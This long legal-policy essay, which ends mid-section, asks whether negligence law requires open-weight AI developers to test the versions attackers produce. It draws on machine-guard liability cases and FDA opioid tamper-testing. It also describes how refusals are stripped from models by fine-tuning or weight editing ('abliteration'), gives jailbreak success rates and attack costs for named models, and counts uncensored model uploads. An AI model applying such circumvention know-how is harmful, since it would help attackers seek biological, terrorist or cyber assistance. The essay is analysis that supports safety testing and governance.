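# Whether Reasonable Care Requires Testing Open-Weight AI Models in the Forms Attackers Would Produce

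## What is released, what attackers run, and what negligence law asks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it answers. Developers who publish such models usually test the version they publish, but attackers can retrain it, remove its refusals or connect it to tools. The legal question is whether a developer that tested only the published version has taken reasonable care, the standard of conduct in negligence law. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI model.

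OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, shows how much a released model can differ from a version an attacker could make. OpenAI's own study of the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), used a test of long written questions about creating a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, so its score gave no indication of how much biology the weights held. Human experts score about 20 per cent. After the team retrained the model to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

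Versions without refusals are also publicly available. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Adam Hadley runs, which put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Full refusals made up 57 per cent of the answers. Two of the models were builds that outsiders had made from open-weight models by removing the safety training, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Two builds are weak evidence for any general rate, but both were available from mainstream model repositories when the team tested them.

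### What a developer publishes

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training, and the released checkpoint is the copy the developer publishes. For gpt-oss-120b, the released checkpoint contains about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Most developers withhold the training code and data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "open-weight" and reserves "open source" for fuller releases.

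Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model uses that knowledge, including how it reasons, which tools it can operate, and which requests it declines. Refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, can leave the underlying knowledge in place. A developer can also limit the knowledge itself by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI did with some biological material.

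Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It is the usual way to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and a common way to undo refusal training, because the new training can reward answers that the developer's training discouraged. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task.

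The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged in *Public Safety* (2024) that removing the safety features from published weights is much easier than training a new model, and requires fewer resources and less technical knowledge. OpenAI, for example, used 2.1 million hours of graphics-processor time to train gpt-oss-120b.

### Three kinds of altered version

An altered version is anything someone makes from the released checkpoint by retraining it, editing its weights or adding tools. Three kinds matter here, and they differ in how much whoever alters the model has to contribute.

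The simplest form is a version with its refusals removed. Fine-tuning can do this. So can "abliteration", a direct edit of the weights that removes the capacity to refuse and needs no training data, though Hadley notes that it sometimes damages the model's performance. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and found at least one method for each that made it highly harmful while preserving most of its general ability. Developers also make such versions, which they call helpful-only versions, to measure what a model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A firm that adapts a model for its own customers may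 therefore be running a version with weakened refusals without knowing it.

A model further trained in dangerous skills can do things that the released checkpoint did badly or could not do. Making one requires more of the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Tse and colleagues also think that the largest models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because running them takes substantial hardware. But one such actor can pass the modified model to many others. Models can also gain dangerous skills as a by-product of legitimate training in general science or network security.

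An attacker can add tools to a model without changing its published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats in training could still answer questions about them when given a suitable textbook or scientific paper. A search tool can fetch such papers. A test of the model alone would have missed this ability, and some tests of altered models might miss it too. Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal representations, and a search tool changes neither.

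Attackers can combine the three. OpenAI's own biology version had no refusals, extra training in biology and a web browser.

### Why a developer cannot take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have withdrawn its own copy, but the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working.

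The remedies available after release are partial. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who have deliberately removed the refusals are the least likely to want it. The protections around a hosted model do not carry over either. A filter that screens questions and answers is a separate program, and anyone running the weights can switch it off. The developer also cannot watch for abuse and close accounts, because running the weights does not require one. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access once the weights are out.

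The maker of a car or a drug can keep taking care after the sale through warnings, repairs and recalls, but the developer of an open-weight model has to take nearly all of that care before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the triggers in their pre-release evaluations more conservatively for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

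Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious, but it does not show that any particular model is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models range from a small language model built for low cost to the work of a company pursuing artificial general intelligence, and it makes little sense to evaluate them all alike.

### Where the question falls in the law of negligence

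Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States it is mostly judge-made state law, so the details vary. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out what a claimant has to prove, to a standard of more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant care. Modern courts define this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it. But there is ordinarily no duty to prevent third parties from doing harm, unless the defendant had a relationship such as custody or actively increased the danger.
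- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of reasonable care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach (factual cause), and it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it (proximate cause).
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered an actual injury, typically to body or property. Skipping a test is not actionable if nobody gets hurt.

Whether a developer should have tested altered versions is a question about breach. The claimant would allege that reasonable care called for a certain test and that the developer did not run it. Foreseeability matters to that allegation, because reasonable care does not require guarding against what no one could expect, and also to proximate cause.

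Reasonable care is an objective standard. On Choi's account, a court would compare the developer with a reasonably prudent one, so ignorance of a commonly used technique would not excuse it, but it would not be at fault for failing to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Tests of altered versions don't fit neatly into either category. Removing refusals by fine-tuning is a familiar technique, but measuring the worst that a capable attacker could do is a new field, and Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure for it. Choi also suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors, because practice is changing too fast for a single standard of reasonableness. Under that approach, what other developers test would matter a good deal.

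### Testing, acting on the results, and liability

Three claims are easy to confuse in this debate: that a developer should test altered versions of its model before release, that it should act on the results, and that it is liable for what other people do with altered versions. The third is the most demanding, and accepting the first does not commit anyone to it.

Casper and colleagues call tampering evaluations necessary because without them a developer cannot fully assess the practical risk of the model it is about to publish. How to act on that assessment is a separate judgement, which also takes account of the benefits of release. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let people adapt a model to languages that its developer ignored. A developer may also find that an altered version is dangerous but hardly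 more so than what anyone can already download. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible, and a low estimate of it contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate over a series of releases.

Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals and to publish the results. He suggests a controlled release, or no release, only when the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable. He insists that this is not an argument against open models, which he considers among the most valuable developments in the field.

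Carelessly skipping a test does not by itself make a developer liable. The test might have shown nothing alarming, or the attacker might have been able to do the same harm with another model. A developer that tested thoroughly may still have been careless in releasing the model despite what it found. In both cases, a court applying negligence law judges the developer's own conduct rather than simply holding it responsible for the attacker's wrong.

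### Two answers

On one view, the released file is the product, and anyone who alters it is responsible for the alteration. The law generally imposes no duty to control third parties, which supports this view. So does Choi's observation that a developer has a stronger case that a harm was unforeseeable if others retrained its model and this substantially changed the model's behaviour. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI takes a somewhat similar view, saying that other people will build the model into many systems and make their own decisions about safety. The possible alterations are also endless, so no developer could meet an unlimited duty to test them. Even Casper and colleagues, who favour such tests, say that running them exhaustively would take a prohibitive amount of computing.

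On the other view, cheap and predictable alterations are part of what the developer releases. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say that earlier evaluations of open-weight models had "one key flaw", namely that they studied the released version. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable route of attack, and worries that thinking of an AI model as a finished product encourages its makers to release it and disclaim responsibility for what happens next. The model card proposes a way to set the missing boundary. It states that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which is far fewer than all possible modifications.

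Much of this disagreement is about who supplied the harmful ability, and the answer depends on the alteration. Choi's phrase about substantially different behaviour does not settle this, since a model without refusals behaves very differently in one respect and much as before in the rest. But whoever removed the refusals added almost nothing, because the knowledge was already in the file when the developer published it. It is hard to describe the result as somebody else's product. An attacker who gathers expert data and spends a great deal of money training the model in a new skill has a far better claim to have made something new. Tools are harder to classify, because a search tool comes from outside the file but OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use one.

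## When a maker must anticipate alteration by others

American courts have long handled cases in which someone altered a product after its sale and the product then injured somebody. Typically, an employer had removed or bypassed the guard on a factory machine. The injured person usually sues both in negligence and in strict products liability, under which the seller of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. The rules vary by state. In well-known cases decided four years apart, courts in New York and New Jersey disagreed on whether it matters that the maker could foresee the alteration.

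### New York: a hole in a safety gate

In 1971, a moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks. The machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate across the moulds, with a Plexiglas window and switches that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the closed gate made impossible, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. Reed-Prentice knew its customer did this, as its representatives had seen the same holes in other machines at the plant, and it had refused in writing to change the design. A jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40 per cent of the liability.

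In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), New York's highest court rejected the claim. Chief Judge Cooke held that a maker is not liable, in strict liability or in negligence, where a later modification substantially alters the product and causes the injury. A maker must allow for foreseeable unintended uses, such as using a screwdriver to pry open a lid. But it need not design a product that nobody can abuse, and it is not liable when someone destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Cooke thought that any wider duty would amount to absolute liability. Workers' compensation law prevented Robinson from suing his employer, but Cooke did not accept this as a reason to widen the maker's duty. A victim of AI misuse may face a similar difficulty, since the attacker may be unknown or have no money.

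Judge Fuchsberg dissented and would have upheld the verdict on ordinary negligence grounds, because Reed-Prentice supplied a dangerous machine knowing how the buyer would misuse it and did not warn the people who would operate it. The machine was the fourth of its kind that Plastic Jewel had bought, and Plastic Jewel had cut the same hole in the other three. An expert had described two safer designs, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, for a machine priced at $28,000.

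### New Jersey: foreseeable alteration goes to the jury

Manuel Soler was hurt by a die-casting machine, which injects molten metal into a two-part mould. As sold, the machine had no safety gate and no interlock to cut the power while a worker's hand was inside, but it started a cycle only when the operator pressed a button. Soler's employer added a gate and a trip wire that restarted the machine whenever a finished casting fell on the wire. Soler reached in to free a stuck casting and the mould closed on his hand, apparently because the falling piece had struck the wire. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the employer had turned the machine into an entirely different one.

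In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the state's Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. Justice Handler agreed that a jury could find the alteration substantial, since it made the machine more dangerous, but this did not defeat the claim. The maker could be liable for the missing gate and interlock if their absence had contributed to the accident, no matter how much else had changed. The maker could also be liable for the alteration itself if the alteration was foreseeable and the maker could have prevented or reduced the danger. The court left these points to the jury, so the decision does not establish that Castmaster was liable.

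The two cases can largely be reconciled on their facts, because Reed-Prentice's machine was safe when it left the factory and Castmaster's arguably never was. The real conflict appears in a case the New Jersey court decided the same day as *Soler*, about a gas heater whose safety controls an employer had removed some fifteen years earlier. The heater was burning gas at about 100 times the intended pressure when it set Fred Brown's clothes on fire. Brown's expert said the heater was completely safe if used as designed, but that its controls came off too easily because they were attached with a standard right-handed thread. He said a left-handed thread would have cost a few pennies more.

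Handler (1984), in *Brown v. United States Stove Co*, expressly rejected New York's approach. Under *Brown*, a maker must consider alterations it could reasonably have anticipated from general experience in the industry, including the removal of a safety feature. The lack of reports of such tampering in the maker's own files was not decisive, because the test is what a maker should have foreseen. New Jersey Courts still use much the same test in their model jury instructions.

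Brown still lost. His evidence showed only that a different thread would have made the controls harder to remove, and the court thought that people determined enough to misuse the heater for fifteen years would have removed them anyway. This precedent makes it harder to argue that a developer is liable because a model's refusals are too easy to remove. No known safeguard reliably survives an attacker who has the weights, so a claimant would do better to argue for another precaution, such as removing hazardous material from the training data or not publishing the weights.

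Justice Schreiber agreed with the result in *Brown* but warned that almost any human action is foreseeable, so a foreseeability test would send nearly every case to a jury. He also found that most courts had sided with the maker where a machine could do its job with the safety device in place. A recent practice guide, *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026), suggests that the maker's defence remains strong. It describes material alteration as barring recovery when it caused the injury, and mentions foreseeability only under the separate defence of misuse.

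### Limits on the New York rule

New York has since made exceptions. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals allowed a claim to proceed over a forklift that its maker sold with a removable overhead guard. Under this exception, as a New York court later described it in *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, the maker loses its defence if it purposefully made the product to permit or encourage use without the safety feature. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals added that a substantial modification does not always defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn. A warning could help a firm that adapts a model without knowing that this may weaken the model's refusals, but it would not stop someone who removes them on purpose.

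The exception most relevant to testing came in 2014. A 16-year-old girl lost her arm when her jacket caught in the driveline of a post-hole digger. The digger had come with a plastic shield over the dangerous part, but the shield repeatedly struck the ground in use, and after about four years the owner removed what was left of it. A replacement cost $40 and took less than half an hour to fit. The shield's supplier had tested the design by freezing a shield and hitting it once with a weight, and by pushing one sideways with 270 pounds of force. Nobody had tested whether it could withstand contact with the ground, although an engineer for the digger's manufacturer admitted that such contact had happened during field trials. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 30 per cent of the liability to the owner and most of the rest to the manufacturer and distributor.

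In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), Judge Abdus-Salaam upheld the verdict. The owner had removed a safety shield that foreseeable use had already destroyed, and a jury could decide that the shield was defective from the start. Plastic Jewel, by contrast, had bypassed a working safety device to suit itself. Her opinion left the *Robinson* rule in force for deliberate removal of working safety devices. A dissenting judge replied that if *Robinson* protected only makers who had designed their products carefully, it would be useless, because those makers would not need its protection.

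This distinction matters for open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. A developer that measures refusals on the released checkpoint but never checks whether they survive ordinary fine-tuning is in much the same position as the companies that never tested the shield against the ground. But *Hoover* is little help to a claimant harmed by an attacker who removed the refusals deliberately.

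### The duty to test before sale

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Under the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and if leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

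Two official comments on this section bear on testing. Comment m makes a seller responsible for reasonable testing before it markets a product, and treats the seller as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. If poor testing or none leads to a defect that causes harm, the seller can be liable. Under comment p, foreseeable misuse, modification and alteration count in deciding whether the maker should have chosen another design, a point that In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* also draws from the comments. But some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and expensive to guard against that the maker has no duty to design or warn against it.

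Together, the comments support testing a product in the altered forms its maker should expect. If foreseeable alterations bear on whether a design is acceptable, a test that ignores them leaves out part of what the maker needs to know. This is an inference, since neither comment expressly requires such tests. Some case law supports narrower testing. According to *Avoiding product liability claims*, the prevailing rule comes from *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Co.*, a federal appeals decision that tied a maker's care to the risk of harm from "normal use". Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has declined to adopt the product-liability Restatement, though it drew on some of the Restatement's principles.

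A claimant also cannot usually win just by proving that the maker failed to run a test. Bexis (2010), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collected decisions that reject any separate duty to test. In one, from 1972, the Iowa Supreme Court overturned a verdict over a rope sling and said that testing becomes material only once there is substantial evidence of a defect. The list is partisan, but comment m likewise requires the poor testing to result in a defect. The claimant must therefore say what the developer should have done differently after the test. In negligence, the answer can be that the developer should not have released the product. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company is careless if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone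 to use.

Ramakrishnan also sees a perverse incentive for companies not to test. Test results can help a claimant prove that a company knew of a danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Comment m reduces the benefit of ignorance by holding the seller to what a reasonable test would have shown. Some benefit remains, because punitive damages generally depend on what the company actually knew or recklessly disregarded.

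### Criminal acts by third parties

The machine cases involve employers and owners who neglect safety to save time or money. A person who retrains a model to help with a biological attack intends serious harm, and the law has separate rules for intentional harm.

Under section 302B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, even if that person's conduct is criminal. Under the official comments, people may ordinarily assume that others will obey the criminal law, but comment e lists exceptions. In his *Robinson* dissent, Fuchsberg relied on the exception for handing something capable of serious harm to a person whom one knows, or has strong reason to believe, is likely to misuse it. The classic example is giving a loaded gun to a young boy.

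This exception is a poor fit for open-weight release. A developer that publishes weights can be confident that some downloaders have bad intentions, but it has no reason to suspect any particular one. A claimant would do better to rely on the more general idea in the same comment, that people must guard against crime when their own act has created a recognisably high risk of it. Under the comments, courts should also weigh the temptation or opportunity that the act offers, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of precautions. Those factors could support a duty to test for mass-casualty misuse even if very few users would attempt it, but they give much less support for testing against every petty fraud.

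On causation, Section 449 provides that a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the chance of that act is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct negligent. Ramakrishnan pairs this rule with a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. That defendant had lost control of the material, whereas an open-weight developer releases its model deliberately. But a model, unlike anthrax, has legitimate everyday uses, which a court would have to weigh against the danger.

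A claimant cannot use section 449 to prove negligence, because it applies only once a court has found the defendant negligent. But if criminal misuse was the reason the developer should have run the test, the section prevents the developer from arguing that the attacker alone was responsible. On Choi's account, the developer can be liable even if it could not have predicted the exact attack, as long as it should have foreseen harm of that general kind.

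### Whether product rules reach model weights

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, as strict products liability requires. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but courts have split on other software. Ramakrishnan argues that even if a model is a product, strict products liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution. A company that gives weights away to promote its other business has arguably distributed them commercially, but a developer with no such motive almost certainly has not.

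Negligence has no such limit, which is why it matters most here. Ramakrishnan expects it to apply to open release unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. A claimant cannot avoid *Robinson* by suing in negligence, though, because Cooke rejected the negligence claim as well. It is unknown whether New York's judges would extend a rule about factory machinery to model weights.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the original release of gpt-oss. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The drafters had in mind software whose source code is openly shared, so it is doubtful whether weights published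 without the training code qualify.

The directive treats misuse and modification separately. A court assessing a product's safety must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as an operator's lapse of concentration. Planning an attack is hardly misuse of that kind. For modifications, the main test is whether a change is substantial under product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the product on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer.

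Under the directive, the original manufacturer can still be liable for a defect that was there from the start, and it owes the victim no less because a third party contributed to the damage. In that respect the directive is closer to *Soler* than to *Robinson*. If a developer lists fine-tuning in its risk assessment, a later fine-tune is harder to classify as a substantial modification, and the person who made it is harder to treat as the new manufacturer. A careful assessment could therefore have the odd effect of leaving the developer as the only manufacturer to sue.

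### How drug companies test tampered opioids

Tort cases give little idea of what testing an altered product would involve, but drug regulation offers a detailed example. An extended-release opioid tablet contains many hours' worth of the drug and releases it slowly, so someone who crushes it can take the whole dose at once. In April 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, guidance for companies that want to market tablets designed to resist such abuse. The guidance is not binding, but it calls for testing the tablets in the forms abusers would make.

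Laboratory staff first try to defeat the tablet's protection. They cut, grate and grind the tablet with ordinary tools such as spoons and coffee grinders, and check whether heating or freezing makes this easier. They try to extract the opioid from whole and crushed tablets with common solvents such as water, vinegar and alcohol, and with less common ones, while varying the temperature, time and amount of stirring. To assess injection, they measure how much drug ends up in a small volume of liquid and whether the liquid will pass through a needle. These tests measure how much effort it takes to defeat the protection; the FDA does not expect any tablet to be abuse-proof.

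Next, researchers compare how quickly the opioid enters people's blood from tampered and intact tablets. Experienced recreational users then take the tampered drug, an ordinary opioid and a placebo without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each. Once the product is on sale, the company studies whether abuse, overdoses and deaths have fallen.

Opana ER, an extended-release form of the opioid oxymorphone made by Endo, shows why the last step matters. In 2012 Endo introduced a version meant to be harder to crush and snort. In 2013 the FDA refused to let the company describe it as abuse-deterrent, partly because people could still readily prepare it for injection. The tablet stayed on the market, and abuse shifted from snorting to injecting. The FDA linked injection of the new version to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and cases of a serious blood disorder. In June 2017 it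 asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed the following month.

Endo designed the new tablet before the 2015 guidance existed, so the episode does not show that the FDA's programme of tests failed. The early evidence showed that injection was possible, but not how many people would switch to it or what would follow. A developer that tests its model against only one method of removing refusals has a similar gap in its knowledge, because attackers can switch to another. Testing several methods narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways to bring out a model's abilities may become clear only after release. By then an open-weight developer can't withdraw the weights as Endo withdrew its tablet, so the argument for testing several methods beforehand is stronger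 for model weights than for tablets.

The analogy is limited because the FDA addressed its guidance to companies that wanted credit for a safety feature, and a regulator's recommendation does not determine what negligence law requires. Drug abusers also mostly harm themselves, whereas an attack planned with a model would harm strangers. The guidance is most useful as evidence that tests of a deliberately altered product can be specific and limited in scope. A company can draw up a list of tools and solvents to test without having to imagine everything anyone might do to a tablet.

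### Applying the rules to altered models

A model with its refusals removed looks at first like a clear case for the *Robinson* defence, since the attacker has destroyed a key safety feature. The claimant gains little by replying that the model already contained the dangerous knowledge when it was released. Reed-Prentice's machine also contained the crushing moulds when it was sold, and the court still called it safe because the gate covered them.

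The claimant's better reply in New York is that the developer invited the modification, whereas Reed-Prentice objected in writing to what its customer was doing. Developers publish weights largely so that other people can fine-tune them, and fine-tuning is also a common way to remove refusals. A court might compare this with the forklift and its removable guard. The developer would answer that permission to adapt a model is not encouragement to remove its safeguards, and a licence that forbids removing them would help the developer. New Jersey's test is more favourable to the claimant because it depends on the industry's reasonable expectations, and Hadley's benchmark found versions with refusals removed on mainstream sites.

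A developer has a much better defence when an attacker has trained the model in dangerous skills, because the attacker supplied much of the harmful ability. Under *Soler*, the claimant would need to show that a defect in the original model contributed to the harm, or that the developer could have foreseen the change and reduced its danger. Under comment p, the developer could argue that such conduct is too unusual and too costly to guard against. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, accept that original developers probably cannot predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification. They still favour requiring those developers to reduce modification risks, but they are proposing regulation, not describing existing tort law.

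Adding tools may not count as an alteration. Connecting a search engine to a model destroys no safety feature, so it is closer to the use of the screwdriver in Cooke's example, which the maker must allow for even if it did not intend it. Where the developer has trained the model to use a browser, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, browsing is an intended use. Even under New York's rule, then, a developer that tests such a model without tools has left out part of the model's ordinary operation. The claimant still faces a difficulty, because a model that has tools may decline harmful requests if its refusals are intact. If the attacker also removed the refusals, the developer can again argue that the alteration destroyed a safety feature.

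Across all three kinds, a court would be more likely to favour the claimant if the attacker needed little effort, because an easy change is easier to foresee, and more likely to favour the developer if the attacker invested heavily. Warnings, licence terms and a record of refusing to assist with dangerous changes also help the developer, as long as its other conduct does not contradict them.

The share of users who alter a product can help either side. In *Brown*, the claimant's expert called tampering common knowledge in the gas industry, while Schreiber pointed out that the maker had sold 50,000 heaters over twenty years without a recorded complaint about tampering. An open-weight developer could argue that malicious users are a tiny fraction of the total. But gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month, so even if one in 100,000 went to someone planning serious harm, there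 would be about thirty such downloads a month. A low rate of misuse is much less reassuring when a single misuse could kill many people than when each does modest damage.

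## Which altered versions are foreseeable

New Jersey's test depends on general experience in the industry, and developers of open-weight models have gained that experience quickly. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, and that models refuse much less often once someone removes that part. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

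Governments have also put developers on notice. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives much the same warning. A developer that publishes weights in late 2026 could hardly claim not to know this. But courts judge foresight as of the time of the conduct, so a developer that published in early 2023 would have a better excuse.

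A developer can't tell from general notice which altered versions to expect. Whether a version is foreseeable depends on who can make it, what it costs them, and how often people do it.

### Versions without refusals

Removing refusals from small models now costs almost nothing. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in an NPR report that the job used to need a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now needs an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 (WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). Free software can make the edit automatically within minutes. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used such software to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

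Large models cost more to alter. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later, after what it described as further safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by the American developer Anthropic. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that a cover story about a security exercise worked in 64 per cent of 50 attempts, and editing the weights worked in all 50.

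The edit took Anthropic's team about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $4,400. That is about a thousandth of the processor time OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. The team estimated that people who had done it before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The edit cut the model's refusal rate on a separate set of clearly harmful requests from over 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, and the model did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware to run, so whoever alters it must also rent or own some.

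Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it keeps its own weights private and competes with Z.ai. But Anthropic's main finding hardly depends on trusting the company, because other people had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of the release, and Gizmodo reports that a start-up in Palo Alto was selling one about a month later. Most people who want a model without refusals therefore don't need to make one themselves.

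### How many altered versions there are

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a popular tool for removing refusals.

Other counts don't quite match this one. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number at about 7,000 in November 2025, describing them as models that a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would find. In May 2026, WYSU reported more than 6,000 "abliterated" models alone, compared with about 600 in 2024. If these counts were comparable, the total would have fallen between November and July while the tools were becoming easier to use. Hugging Face has removed some models, but differences in counting are a likelier explanation. A keyword search can match a model's name or description, whereas a tag is a label the uploader chooses.

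All three counts include repeat uploads of one altered model in different file formats, and they miss altered models that are unlabelled, posted elsewhere or never shared. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, describes a way to find unlabelled ones by tracing how models derive from one another and from particular training data. The counts still establish that there are several thousand altered models, and the exact number matters little for foreseeability. Unlike the heater company in *Brown*, which could say that nobody had complained of tampering in twenty years, Z.ai can find altered copies of GLM-5.3 by searching for its name.

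Figures on how much altered models are used are weaker. The maker of one removal tool says people have used it to create over 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total, according to Akerman, but downloads don't measure how many people use the models or how many of those users are malicious. WYSU describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a named building, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Police trainers and security researchers also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

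A developer can therefore be almost certain that someone will remove its model's refusals, but much less certain how many users of the altered version will hurt anyone. A claimant needs to show that the developer could foresee both the alteration and the harm. Because the alteration is foreseeable, it is sensible to test the altered version, and the test helps the developer foresee harm by showing how much the version could do.

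### What tampering does to safety and ability

An altered version is less of a threat if the alteration also makes the model much less capable. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, measures both how harmful a model becomes and how capable it remains. It tests 21 models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five with added defences against tampering, against nine attacks. Six attacks retrain the model on harmful examples. Two retrain it on harmless data, as a firm might when adapting a model for ordinary work, and one disturbs the model's internal signals as it runs without changing its weights. For most pairings of model and attack, TamperBench tries 40 combinations of settings, because an attacker who fails once can try again.

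A grading program scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pairing, the team reported the most harmful version that lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

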